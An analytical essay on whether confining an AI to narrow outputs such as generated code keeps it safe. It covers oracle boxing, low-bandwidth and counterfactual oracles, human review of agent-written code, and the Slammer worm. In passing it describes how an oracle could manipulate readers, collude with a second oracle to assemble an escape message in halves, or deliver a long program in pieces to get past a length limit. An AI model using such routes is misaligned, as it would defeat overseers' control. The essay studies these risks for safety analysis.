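# Generated code as the AI output with the shortest path to action

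## The argument that a narrow output makes an AI system safe

A chess engine and a code-generating AI system each produce one kind of output. The engine takes in a position and returns a move, which affects only a game, and only if somebody plays it. The code generator takes in a request in ordinary language and returns a program, which might sort a list of customers or delete it. The person who asked for the program may not be able to tell which it does by reading the code.

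One of the older proposals in AI safety is to restrict a system to a single narrow kind of output, so that a person has to act on the output before it affects the world. Part of the appeal is that controlling the output is supposed to be enough, so nobody has to understand or correct the system's inner workings. A chess engine fits this proposal well, but generated code fits it less well because a computer can run a program with no further human step.

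An AI system can affect things outside itself only through its output channel. For a chess engine, that channel is the move it prints. An oracle is an AI system that only answers questions, so its answers are its whole output channel. *Oracle AI*, a wiki entry on the forum LessWrong, credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

A program has no effect until it is executed, meaning that a computer carries out its instructions. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a program do what its owner did not intend. A typical example is a search box that passes a visitor's text straight to the company's database, which then runs any command typed in place of a search word. A backdoor is functionality that someone deliberately hid in a program, such as a second password that only the author knows. A vulnerability and a backdoor can look the same in the code because they differ in the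 author's intent.

A sandbox is an environment that limits which files, networks and devices a running program can reach. The *Sandbox* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adds that an application in a sandbox usually has no access to the file system or the network. Writers on oracles use the word for the enclosure around the AI system, while programmers use it for the enclosure around a program, including one that an AI system wrote. A secure enclosure around the AI does not restrict a program that someone has copied out of it.

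### Four premises

The narrow-output argument is the claim that an AI system is safe, or much safer, because it can emit only one limited kind of output. Written out in full, it needs four premises:

1. The system emits only one kind of output.
2. Outputs of that kind take effect only through a person or process that can refuse them.
3. Harmful outputs of that kind are few or recognisable.
4. A system built for that output lacks abilities elsewhere.

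A chess engine satisfies all four premises. It outputs moves, a player can decline to play them, the worst legal move loses a game, and an engine built only for chess cannot write a persuasive letter. A general-purpose chatbot behind a filter that passes only "yes" or "no" satisfies premise 1 but fails premise 4, since it still has everything it has learned about people and software. Whether premise 4 holds affects how much safety depends on the other premises. A fairly careless reader is enough of a safeguard if the system really has no other abilities, but a system that has them may be better at persuasion, or at concealing a flaw, than the reader is at noticing.

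Safety engineers use versions of these premises today, under other names. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) classifies the claims in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. An "actuation-limited" system cannot send direct commands to machinery, and a "modality-limited" one handles only certain kinds of input or output, such as text. Both claims depend on the design around the system. The paper distinguishes them from intrinsic claims, which depend on the system's own inability to do something or on its refusals. Premise 1 is a claim about design, so an engineer can check it by looking at what the system connects to. Premise 4 is much harder to check because it is an intrinsic claim about the inside of a trained model.

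*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* defends premise 4. It rates systems on autonomy, generality and intelligence, where intelligence means competence at a task. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, rates high on intelligence alone, and a robotic lawn mower on autonomy alone. The document calls both easy to control. It also says that a self-driving car better than any human driver would pose a negligible risk of loss of control, because its generality would be low. This claim covers only loss of control, and such a car could still kill a pedestrian. The argument also applies only to systems whose internal capabilities are narrow, so it does not show that a general model would be safe if it happened to output only protein structures.

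Premises 2 and 3 look strongest where the output is a single figure or label. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws its lessons from policing, observes that a single-task system returns something bounded, such as a risk score or a match probability. That makes it easy to specify where the automated judgement ends and human responsibility begins. The paper also cites the record of narrow AI in criminal justice as proof that bounded outputs and a clear division of responsibility do not guarantee safety. A wrong risk score causes harm when an official accepts it, and the power to reject scores offers little protection if officials rarely use it.

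### Oracles and the people who consult them

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, examined the argument in its hardest case, an oracle more intelligent than any human. They saw no strong reason to treat human intelligence as an upper limit for machines, and they reviewed how people might keep control of such a system.

Several of these methods apply to the output. One is to throttle it by limiting how much information can pass through the channel. A system allowed to answer only in a few words has less room for persuasion than one allowed to write essays. The paper also judges the risk lower for an oracle whose competence covers a limited domain, which is an early form of premise 4. It favors answers that people can check and whose consequences they can reverse. A proof of a theorem fits well, since mathematicians can go through it line by line before anyone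 relies on it. Advice on how to restructure a national economy does not, because people could check it only by following it and seeing the consequences.

They warn that an oracle throttled in these ways can still steer people. Short answers add up over a long series of questions, and when several true answers are available, the choice among them can push the questioner in one direction. LessWrong's summary of the paper also mentions psychological vulnerabilities that an oracle could exploit through social engineering, which means manipulating people to get past a safeguard. The paper concludes that an AI that only answers questions might be safer than an unrestricted one but is still potentially dangerous.

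Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, gave an informal argument for why an oracle, a system that only answers questions, might still steer people. LessWrong also summarises it. He argued that an oracle has to select correct beliefs from a far larger number of incorrect ones, and that this selection is already the pursuit of a goal. More computing power would serve that goal, so a capable enough oracle would have a reason to acquire it. The argument moves rather quickly from selecting correct answers to acting to get more of them. For example, a pocket calculator gives correct answers but shows no sign of acting to get more.

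*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes an oracle that interacts with a persistent world as an agent whose actions consist of text, with less control and bandwidth than other agents. Suppose its only goal is to minimise future prediction error. It could do this by making better predictions, but also by making the world more predictable or by getting users to ask questions with more predictable answers. The goal therefore implies an incentive to manipulate, even if nobody deliberately adds one.

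On this account, the danger starts in training, which suggests addressing it there. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose a predictor whose training never uses the downstream effects of its answers as a signal. They note that earlier work on oracles tried to contain a superintelligence that was already complete. Under assumptions about the training process, they prove an upper bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. The bound is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any given level of training loss, multiplied by the factor by which training can enlarge that share. With a share of one in a million and a factor of ten, the probability would be at most one in 100,000. They argue that both quantities should be small but have not measured them for a real system. The result covers harms that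 require many coordinated errors or very large ones, not honest mistakes or deliberate misuse. In this design, most of the safety comes from how the system is trained, and comparatively little from its narrow output.

Premise 2, the power to refuse, is hard to apply even to an oracle with no goals. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, points out that people consult an oracle because they want its answer to influence them. His example is a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed, knowing that her investors will also see the answer. If the oracle announces a probability of 0.1, people put in less money and effort, and 0.1 turns out to be right. If it announces 0.9, that also turns out to be right. A reader who checks for accuracy will find nothing wrong with either answer, yet the choice between them may decide whether the company succeeds.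 Heitzig proposes that the oracle report a set of probabilities, computed by a rule that people set in advance, so that the system has no choice to make. The answer still influences the founder, which he regards as the purpose of asking.

### The low-bandwidth oracle

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) turned the idea of a throttled output into a specific design, a low-bandwidth oracle that may choose only from a short list of answers that people have judged safe beforehand. Because nobody knows how easily a very capable system could manipulate its users, they assume the worst. In their model, the enclosure is perfect, the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, and escape brings it the highest possible reward. They also mention informal experiments in which a person playing the oracle often talked another into releasing it.

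The model is a Markov decision process, a standard description of a decision in terms of states, available actions and rewards. The oracle begins in a state called start, just after a person has asked a question. It then selects one output from {o₁, o₂, …, oₙ, e}. The ordinary outputs o₁ to oₙ end the episode with an ordinary reward. The escape action e is a message that eventually leads to the system's release, and it earns the maximum reward. Any intelligent system that maximises reward will select e. Raising the rewards for good answers does not change this, because the model assumes that e earns more than any of them.

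The low-bandwidth design removes e from the options. The oracle receives a list L = {l₁, l₂, …, lₘ} of allowed answers and can output nothing else. At the extreme, L contains only "yes" and "no". Longer lists are harder to make safe because nobody knows what e looks like. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest estimating K, the minimum size of a dangerous message, and allowing only messages shorter than K. They don't say how to estimate K, and an estimate that is too high would allow e again. K presumably also depends on who or what reads the message. Armstrong and O'Rourke have human readers in mind, who need a certain amount of content before a message can persuade them.

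A short list does not confine the oracle to trivial questions. Let L contain the names of 32 companies, and let the question be which company's shares will perform best over the next week. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose the reward

R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1)

for an answer o, where |L| is the number of allowed answers and r(o) is the rank that the named company actually reaches. Naming the best performer earns (32 − 1)/31 = 1, and naming the worst earns 0.

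A published prediction may raise the share price it predicts. The authors therefore recommend questions whose best answer stays the best after people have read it. They warn most strongly against questions where merely naming an unlikely possibility makes it likely, since the oracle then determines the outcome instead of describing it.

Their other design, the counterfactual oracle, avoids this problem because it earns a reward only in occasional episodes in which an automatic system scores the answer and no person ever reads it. It therefore gains nothing by manipulating a reader. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies, where a published prediction partly fulfilled itself. For example, a company due to earn 6 would earn 7.8 if the network publicly predicted 6. The network's error fell to zero for unread predictions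 but stayed above zero for published ones. It had learned to predict what would happen if nobody saw its answer, which is a drawback when somebody is going to act on that answer.

The low-bandwidth oracle also needs an episodic reward, meaning that the system maximises only the reward for its next output and gives no weight to what happens after later questions. Otherwise, it could accept a poor reward on several answers while it assembled e in parts, each of them on the approved list.

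The same thing can happen with two oracles. Suppose people are confident that any 5-bit message is safe. There are 2⁵ = 32 such messages, so L has 32 entries. The question they want to ask has 1,024 = 2¹⁰ possible answers, so an answer takes 10 bits. They might ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. The possible pairs form the set L × L, which has 32 × 32 = 1,024 members, one for each answer. But people judged only the 5-bit messages to be safe, not the 10-bit messages made by joining them. If one of the 10-bit messages is e, both of its halves are in L, so each oracle can supply one half. The reader then puts the halves together, and both systems receive the reward for escape.

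Armstrong and O'Rourke's remedy is to run the first oracle, verify its 5 bits, reward it and shut it down before starting the second. This works only if people can verify the first answer without the second. They can if the answer is the combination to a lock with two 32-position dials, each of which clicks when it is right. But if the question is which of 1,024 chemical compounds works best against a disease, the first half of the answer only narrows the choice to a group of 32. To verify that half alone, a laboratory would have to test compounds from all the groups, which is the work the oracle was supposed to save.

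The case of several oracles is plausible. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) remarks that building one oracle would presumably be evidence that more could exist. Current models already show a related weakness. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that some combinations of queries are unsafe even though each query is safe by itself.

A chess engine and a code generator also differ in how many outputs they can produce. White has 20 legal first moves, so 5 bits are more than enough to encode an opening move. A program of 100 characters, at 8 bits a character, is 800 bits long. There are 2⁸⁰⁰ possible texts of that length, a number with 241 digits. Nobody can approve them one by one in advance, so a safeguard for code has to depend on recognising harmful programs when they appear.

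The argument also has to account for the channels a program can use when it runs. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) models an AI agent as an oracle whose output is a program to be executed, and notes that the execution may involve external tools with their own input and output channels. The oracle in this model still emits one kind of output, as premise 1 requires, but the program can use channels that the oracle never had.

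## How many steps separate an output from its effect

The path to action is the series of human, physical or automatic steps between an output and its effect in the world. The power to refuse an output (premise 2) gives more or less protection depending on this path. The table compares the paths of six kinds of output in ordinary use. The delays are rough and assume that nobody holds the output back.

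| Output | Who or what interprets it | Physical work that follows | Typical delay | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move in a closed game | A player or the game's software | None, or moving a piece | Seconds | The player |
| Forecast | Someone with a decision to make | Whatever the decision requires | Hours to years | The decision-maker |
| Written advice | The reader | Whatever the reader does about it | Minutes to years | The reader, and anyone whose help the reader needs |
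| Protein or DNA design | Biologists | A laboratory makes the molecule and tests it | Weeks for a first sample, often years for a medicine | The DNA supplier, the laboratory, regulators |
| Engineering drawing | Engineers and builders | Manufacture or construction | Days for a small part, years for a bridge | The client, the workshop, inspectors |
| Program | A computer | None | Often under a second | Whoever controls the computer |

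A protein design has one of the longest paths from output to effect. It starts as a string of letters. Someone has to order the matching DNA, a supplier has to synthesise it, and a laboratory has to put it into cells, purify the protein they make and test it. People can stop the work at any of these points, so the slowness is useful for safety because it gives them time to refuse. Many designs turn out not to work, and scientists experience the slow testing as a bottleneck. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), which draws on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, calls the validation of AI-generated ideas the biggest question for policymakers and science funders.

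A computer can run a program without anyone needing to understand it, and the machine on which an AI system writes a program can usually run it too.

People can shorten these paths. An investment fund can feed a forecast straight into its trading software, and a laboratory can connect a design program to a machine that makes DNA. But somebody has to build each link, and the laboratory's link still leads to physical work. Code can also take longer than a forecast to have an effect. A hurricane forecast may start an evacuation within hours, while a bank may take weeks to put a new program into use. Code has a short path in the sense that very few steps are necessary, although an organisation can add more.

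### Direct commands

Some outputs have a shorter path than code. When a system sends a stock exchange an order to sell 1,000 shares, the order is already an action, and the sale may go through within a fraction of a second. An instruction telling a robot arm to lower its gripper is also already an action. A program still has to be started, so it is one step further from its effect. Code therefore has the shortest path only among outputs that describe or specify something, like those in the table.

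Whether a text is a direct command depends on where it goes. "Sell 1,000 shares" is advice when it appears on a screen, but it becomes a trade when it is sent to an exchange in the exchange's order format over a live connection. The designer of a narrow system can leave out that connection. Leaving it out helps less with code, because any suitable computer that receives the program can run it.

Coding agents blur the distinction between programs and direct commands. These AI systems work through software tasks by themselves, writing files and running commands. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, writes and runs commands in the shell, the part of a computer system that carries out typed instructions. A shell command that deletes a folder is both a one-line program and a direct command.

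### From request to running program

Suppose an online shop asks a coding agent for a program that runs every night and deletes customer accounts unused for three years.

The agent first saves the program in the shop's repository, which holds the company's code and a record of every change, or commit. The agent works in a separate copy, so the live shop doesn't change. Chatbot users often still copy code from the chat window into a file, but an agent saves it without help. So far, the only human decisions have been to make the request and to give the agent access to the repository.

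The next step is the build, which is normally automatic. A build program translates the code into a form that the computer can execute and fetches any ready-made components the code relies on. Some languages, such as Python, need no separate translation.

Testing usually starts automatically too. According to Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code*, a commit commonly triggers checks for leftover "to-do" notes, checks of the code's layout, and tests of whether the new code works with the programs and services around it. For the shop, one test might create two old accounts and one recent account, run the program, and check that only the recent one remains. Because such a test runs the program, the code often runs for the first time before anybody has approved it, although normally with invented data and away from the live system, sometimes in a sandbox.

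The agent then opens a pull request, a proposal to merge its change into the main version of the code. A colleague reads the change and accepts it, sends it back or rejects it. This review is the main point at which a person can refuse the change. In this case, the reviewer has to decide what "used" means, because a customer who hasn't logged in for three years may still have money on a gift card.

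Deployment means putting a program into use on the systems it is meant for. In some companies a person decides when to deploy. In others, merging the code triggers deployment automatically, so the reviewer's approval is the last human decision.

Once generated code is scheduled, nobody has to approve each run. For example, a shop might use generated code to delete accounts based on their login records. A scheduler, a program that starts other programs at set times, runs the code at two o'clock every morning. If the shop later changes how it records logins, the code may start deleting the wrong accounts.

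In a software shop that merges generated code before deploying it, people make at least two decisions, to request the code and to merge it, and perhaps a third at deployment. Someone who wants the same program on their own computer can skip nearly all of this process by saving the file and typing one command.

### The "master" program

In a 2011 correspondence about the value of the Singularity Institute, a small organisation that worked on the risks of AI, Holden Karnofsky and Jaan Tallinn argued about how much safer an AI is if it only gives answers and does not act on them. Karnofsky was a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Tallinn was a founding engineer of Skype. Karnofsky thought that a very capable oracle, able to calculate the consequences of different actions, could simply report them without taking any action (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011).

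Tallinn answered on May 13 that this arrangement was unstable because someone could connect a trivial "master" program to the oracle, deliberately or through a bug. His example was a program that repeatedly queries the oracle about which data packets to send over the internet to minimise the oxygen in the atmosphere. The oracle still only answers questions, but the two programs together form an optimizer, a system that selects and takes actions to reach a goal.

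Two days later, after Tallinn had restated the point, Karnofsky compared his oracle to Google Maps. The user enters a destination, gets a route, and can ask for a different one. Google Maps doesn't drive the car unless someone connects it to the car, which he called "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person".

Karnofsky also sketched the oracle in a few lines of code. The program predicts the outcome of each possible action, scores the outcomes by what the user wants, and keeps the best action. The last line passes that action to a function called "report", which shows it to the user. A programmer could turn this sketch into Tallinn's optimizer by replacing the last line with one that carries out the action and putting the program in a loop.

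On May 25 Tallinn asked whether Karnofsky agreed that this extension was rather trivial. Karnofsky replied, "Probably though not definitely". He was not sure that a program that could only send data could accomplish as much as a well-funded, able-bodied person. He had already granted that the oracle would be enormously dangerous, but he worried more about a person using it to gain control of the world than about someone attaching a master program.

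In June he added that he thought nearly all software makes predictions and suggestions to people, who don't connect it to anything that acts until they are very confident that this is safe. Tallinn gave a probability of less than 10%, and probably less than 1%, to the scenario as he understood it, in which the first AI with general abilities would be an oracle of this kind, it would have no side effects, and nobody would use it to build a different kind of AI. These were personal estimates, and Karnofsky thought that much of the disagreement came from differing intuitions.

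Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2012 that most software acts without human approval. Computers reallocate memory, cars adjust their fuel mix, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. He thought people overlooked this because they notice the programs they interact with. Designers leave the human out when human advice costs too much or adds too little.

Yudkowsky gave examples without a count, but they are hard to dispute. They partly fit Karnofsky's claim, since car makers test a control system before letting it act on its own. But they are evidence against the idea that software only advises people, because after the testing nobody approves each adjustment of the fuel mix.

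The comparison with a car works less well for code. Companies needed years of engineering to build cars that could follow a route without a driver, but the program that connects generated code to action already exists, as the ordinary command to run a file. Using that command is easy and tempting, since people usually ask for a program because they want to run it.

### How much of the human step remains

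Anthropic told the US stock-market regulator in a filing that its model Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) notes that the filing doesn't define a contribution or state how much of the code goes into use without human edits. The figure therefore doesn't show how closely anyone checks the code. Engineers at Anthropic still choose the work, review the changes and decide what to merge, according to WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Says Claude Now Writes 80% of Its Production Code* (2026).

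The average engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, so colleagues who wanted to read all of it would have about 45 times as much to read. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic had more than 30,000 agents at work at any one time in August. The company had 5,300 employees at the end of September, so there were nearly six agents per employee, counting those who don't write software.

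Fortune's *100 percent of code at Anthropic and OpenAI is now AI written* (2026) quotes a January post by Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, who wrote that he had shipped 22 pull requests in one day and 27 the day before, all of them entirely AI-written. In an eight-hour day, 27 pull requests leave just under 18 minutes for each, even if he did nothing else. That may be plenty for a small correction, but it is probably too little for a large change.

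Human review had become the bottleneck at Anthropic by June, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The company also has a version of Claude check each proposed change for bugs and security flaws before the merge, according to Anthropic's description quoted on the link blog skybrian-links. Anthropic ran the tool on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its website claude.ai.

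Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety report for the model of that name, finds that some parts of AI research are becoming automated while humans remain involved. According to a Russian news article on the report, *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), AI wrote more than 75% of the company's production code, but about 88% of changes still needed a person's input. The share of pull requests that staff delegated entirely to an agent rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September. A person checks every change before release, including the fully delegated ones, so the 88% counts only human help in making the changes.

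Evidence from a wider group of companies also suggests that review is more than a formality. Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard compared over 700 software firms before and after they adopted coding agents, using records up to March 2026. Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software por agentes* (2026) reports that lines of code rose by 30%, while the average time between a pull request and its merge rose by 49%. The share of requests that human reviewers sent back nearly doubled. AI systems wrote only 23% of the review comments, although 80% of the firms used some AI review. The number of completed features didn't change significantly. Other changes at these firms may explain part of the difference, but the results are hard to reconcile with reviewers simply approving whatever an agent sends them.

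Agents started more than 40% of the pull requests on GitHub, the largest site for storing and sharing code, in September 2026, up from 17% in March. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) puts the September number at 110 million, about six times the March number. These figures don't show how many of the requests a person read before they were merged.

### Approving single actions

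A coding agent may run hundreds of commands before it opens a pull request, and a reviewer sees only the finished change. Claude Code originally asked users to approve each action by default, but many switched this off. According to the software company Cosmic's summary of Anthropic's February 2026 study, new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The study, which The Greek Courier reposted as *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), describes a steady accumulation of trust, but adds that some users may only have been adjusting the settings to suit their preference for more independence.

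Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gave more detailed figures in August. Users approve 97% of permission requests. Most commands are harmless, so even a very careful user would approve nearly all of them, and the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Their settings are better evidence of how they use the power to refuse. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the permission checks bypassed. Nearly half of active users of the command-line version have written a rule that lets certain commands run without a request. Many of these rules cover any program in a language such as Python, which in practice allows almost anything.

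Anthropic also tested whether people refuse dangerous commands. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers refused only 6 commands that the check allowed, so using both would have stopped 943 (89.6%).

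The testers weren't working on their own projects and might have taken more care if their own files had been at risk. Anthropic also sells the product it was testing. But the gap is so large that more careful testers would probably have narrowed it but not closed it.

Anthropic has since made the automated check the default for new sessions on several of its plans. The check allows actions it classifies as safe and blocks those it classifies as risky. When an action is blocked, the agent tries another approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for manual approval. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems, but most other commands in these sessions now run without a person's approval.

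### Steering and tests as checks

One reply to these figures is that people still have control but now exercise it at other points. Claude Code users approve nearly every command but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before it starts. A plan is shorter than the code and easier to judge. The human input in most of Google DeepMind's changes is also a form of control, because someone who steers the work can stop it before there is anything to review.

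Tests can also refuse code. A company can set up its repository so that a change that fails a test can't be merged. CodeMender, an agent that repairs security flaws (Google DeepMind, 2025), automatically checks its own patches, among other things for whether they fix the cause of the flaw without breaking anything else. Only the patches that pass go to a human reviewer. Tests count under Premise 2, which requires a person or a process that can refuse.

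Approval rates for single commands do understate how much control people have, as the reply says, but approving a plan is different from approving the program that carries it out. The shop's manager may approve a plan to delete accounts that nobody has used for three years, and the program may still compare the dates the wrong way round and delete the active customers. A test with one old and one recent account would catch that mistake, but it would not catch a wrong idea of what "used" means if the agent wrote both the program and the test. If the agent counts only logins, neither will account for the customer with the gift card, and the test will pass.

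## Why a short program can have a large effect

Armstrong and O'Rourke suggested allowing an oracle any message below a certain length, as an alternative to a list of approved answers. For a system that writes code, the limit might allow every program shorter than 200 characters. Such a limit is easy to enforce, but it hardly restricts what the programs can do.

### Counting outputs and measuring effects

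An output of n bits can take 2ⁿ different forms, but that number doesn't measure how much the choice among them matters. A one-bit answer about whether to evacuate a city may move a million people, while a novel of several million bits may only briefly affect a few readers.

A computer, unlike a human reader, doesn't need persuading. It carries out any valid instruction, however short.

A limit on length restricts how much information the output itself can contain. An AI system limited to 3,000 bits can't write out a copy of its own parameters, which take up gigabytes. But it may be able to write a short program that would copy the parameter file if somebody ran the program on a computer with access to that file.

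### Repetition, existing software and outside data

A few instructions can have a large effect because a computer can repeat them. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, give the example of a program that prints 10,000 ones: "for i := 1 to 10000; print 1". It has 28 characters. Adding three zeros makes it print ten million ones, with only 31 characters. If the instruction inside the loop sends an email instead of printing a digit, adding those zeros increases the number of emails from 10,000 to ten million.

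*Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) gives a more extreme example, a tower of powers of two. A tower of four twos equals 65,536. A tower of five has 19,729 digits, and a tower of six has more digits than there are atoms in the observable universe. The programs that compute these towers can differ by a single character. No computer could finish printing the last number, because time, memory and electricity limit repetition, but you can't tell those limits from the program's length.

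A short program can also use software that is already on the machine. The online shop that wants to delete customer accounts unused for three years probably keeps them in a database. The command `DELETE FROM customers` deletes all of them. It has only 21 characters, or 168 bits, because the database software already contains the code for deleting records. The command the shop wants is longer because it must include the three-year condition. A limit of 30 characters would therefore allow the command that deletes every account and block the one that deletes only the old ones. Conditions, checks and requests for confirmation make a program safer but longer, so a tight limit tends to remove them.

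Shorter code isn't reliably safer in practice either. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) compared 787,562 human-written functions (self-contained pieces of a program) with versions that AI models wrote from the same descriptions. The AI versions had roughly half as many lines, but in Python and Java a security scanner found more problems in them, and more severe ones. In C, it found fewer severe memory errors in the AI versions than in the human ones. Most of the models were old by current standards, and a scanner's warning is not a confirmed flaw, but the results give little reason to use length as a measure of risk.

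Finally, a program can fetch data while it runs. People often install software with a one-line command that downloads and runs a file, which can be any size. Someone who approves the command hasn't seen the file, and the file's owner can change it afterward. If a stranger wrote the file, the AI system chose only where to get it. If the AI system wrote the file earlier, it has got around the limit by delivering a long program in pieces, much like two oracles that each supply half of a dangerous message.

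### What counts as short

The Kolmogorov complexity of a text is the length of the shortest program that prints the text and then stops. It is very small for a text of 10,000 ones, but almost always about 10,000 bits for the results of 10,000 coin tosses, because a program usually can't do better than list them.

There are fewer than 2ᵐ programs shorter than m bits, and each prints at most one text. So fewer than one in 1,024 texts of a given length can be printed by a program more than 10 bits shorter than the text. A length limit on programs therefore restricts how many different results they can produce, but any one of those results can be enormous.

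The measure seems to depend on the programming language, since a task that takes one line in Python may take ten in another language. The invariance theorem puts a limit on this dependence. For Python and an older language called LISP, it states that

|C_LISP(x) − C_Python(x)| ≤ b

for every text x. Here C is the length of the shortest program for x in each language, and b is a fixed number that doesn't depend on x.

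The proof uses a translator, which is a LISP program that can run any Python program. Putting it in front of the shortest Python program for x makes a LISP program for x that is longer than the Python one only by the length of the translator. A translator in the other direction proves the other half of the result.

For long texts, b hardly matters. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science? (2008)* quotes the Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, who expected complexities measured in different reasonable languages to differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands, so the complexity of *War and Peace* would be practically the same in all of them. But Bédard notes that b may be large. This matters for a safety limit, which applies to short texts. If the limit is 500 bits, a difference of a few hundred bits between languages may determine whether a harmful program fits within it.

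Someone could even design a language in which a single 1 stands for the shop's entire account-deletion program. The theorem would still hold, because b would have to cover the length of that program. But under a limit on the AI system's output, the program would count as only one bit.

Ordinary computers are closer to this extreme case than to a blank machine. Conditional complexity, written C(x | y), is the length of the shortest program for x when the machine already has y. On a company's server, y includes the operating system, the database and all the code the company has ever installed. An instruction to run any of this software needs only enough bits to name it. On a computer without a database, the 21 characters that delete the shop's customer records produce an error message.

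This makes it hard to estimate the size of the smallest dangerous program, and so to choose a safe limit. As Grünwald and Vitányi explain, no program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every text. A search may find shorter and shorter programs, but in general there is no way to tell whether an even shorter one exists. A search for the shortest harmful program would face a similar problem. Each discovery would show that the limit has to be lower, while a failed search would prove little. The size of the smallest dangerous program could also change whenever somebody installs new software on the machine.

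### The Slammer worm

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without anyone having to start it. The Slammer worm, also known as Sapphire, began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on January 25, 2003, among computers that ran certain Microsoft database software. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) calls it the fastest worm in history and gives its size as 376 bytes (3,008 bits), about the length of a short paragraph of English.

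The same researchers' earlier report, *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003), found that the number of infected machines doubled about every 8.5 seconds in the first minute. At that pace, one infected machine would become about 130 after a minute and 75,000 after less than two and a half minutes. The real spread slowed because the copies used up the available network capacity, but Slammer still reached more than 90% of the vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Moore and colleagues recorded 74,856 infected addresses in the first half hour and thought the true number was higher.

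After about three minutes, the machines infected by the Slammer worm were sending more than 55 million copies a second. Each copy took up 404 bytes including its address information, so a program of 376 bytes was producing some 22 gigabytes of traffic every second. Slammer contained no instructions to damage anything, but the traffic alone put cash machines out of action, led airlines to cancel flights and disabled data-entry terminals at an emergency call center in Bellevue, Washington. Many network operators began to block the traffic within an hour, but by then the worm had infected almost every machine it could.

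Slammer consisted mainly of a small loop that ran repeatedly and used operating system functions already on each machine. It also depended on tens of thousands of machines having the same flaw, and its 3,008 bits did nothing on a computer without that flaw.

Two other worms of the period were much longer than Slammer. Code Red, from 2001, took up about 4,000 bytes and Nimda about 60,000. Code Red infected more machines than Slammer, over 359,000, but the number of infected machines doubled only every 37 minutes. Slammer spread faster partly because it was short enough to fit in a single network packet. A limit of 1,000 bytes would have blocked Code Red and Nimda but not Slammer, the fastest of the three.

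Slammer showed that 3,008 bits can be enough to disrupt computers around the world. But a person wrote the worm, and Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw months before it appeared, so we can't infer from this case how often AI systems write harmful code or how far a worm would get today.

The 5-bit limit in Armstrong and O'Rourke's example would have excluded Slammer, which is about 600 times as long. It would also exclude practically every other program, since a single character of code normally takes 8 bits. Useful code is often as long as Slammer or longer. *PromptResponse* (2026) measured the code fragments that language models wrote for a set of programming tasks. The fragments averaged between 209 and 228 characters, depending on the format of the request, and ranged from 41 to 1,321. Slammer is 376 bytes, so the average fragment is more than half as long and the longest is three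 and a half times as long. This comparison is rough because Slammer's bytes are machine code, which is usually more compact than the text programmers write.

Many generated programs are far longer than these fragments. In the chatbot conversations that *WildCode Revisited* (2025) examined, pieces of Python code averaged 26 lines and pieces of C or C++ code averaged 44. *ProgramBench* (2026) had models rebuild entire programs from scratch, and the high-scoring solutions had a median length of 1,173 lines. Even at ten characters a line, that is more than 90,000 bits. A limit that allowed programs of this size would be about thirty times the size of Slammer.

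### What remains of the length limit

With 5 bits there are only 32 possible programs, and a person who spends an hour on each can inspect them all in 32 hours. With 10 bits there are 1,024, which would take one person about half a year of full-time work. With 20 bits there are more than a million, which would take some 500 years. The number of possible 3,008-bit outputs has 906 digits.

The 5 bits in such an arrangement select a program from a list, and the programs can be any length. For example, the shop could keep 32 maintenance programs, some of them thousands of lines long, and let an AI system pick which one to run each night. The shop's protection would come from inspecting those programs. If an employee added a program that deletes the wrong accounts, 5 bits would be enough to start it. A short output helps only because it keeps the list small enough for people to check.

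The inspection also has to cover everything the AI system can influence. Suppose one program on the list deletes the accounts named in a certain file. If the AI system can write to that file, it controls far more than 5 bits, and the people who approved the program have not seen the names.

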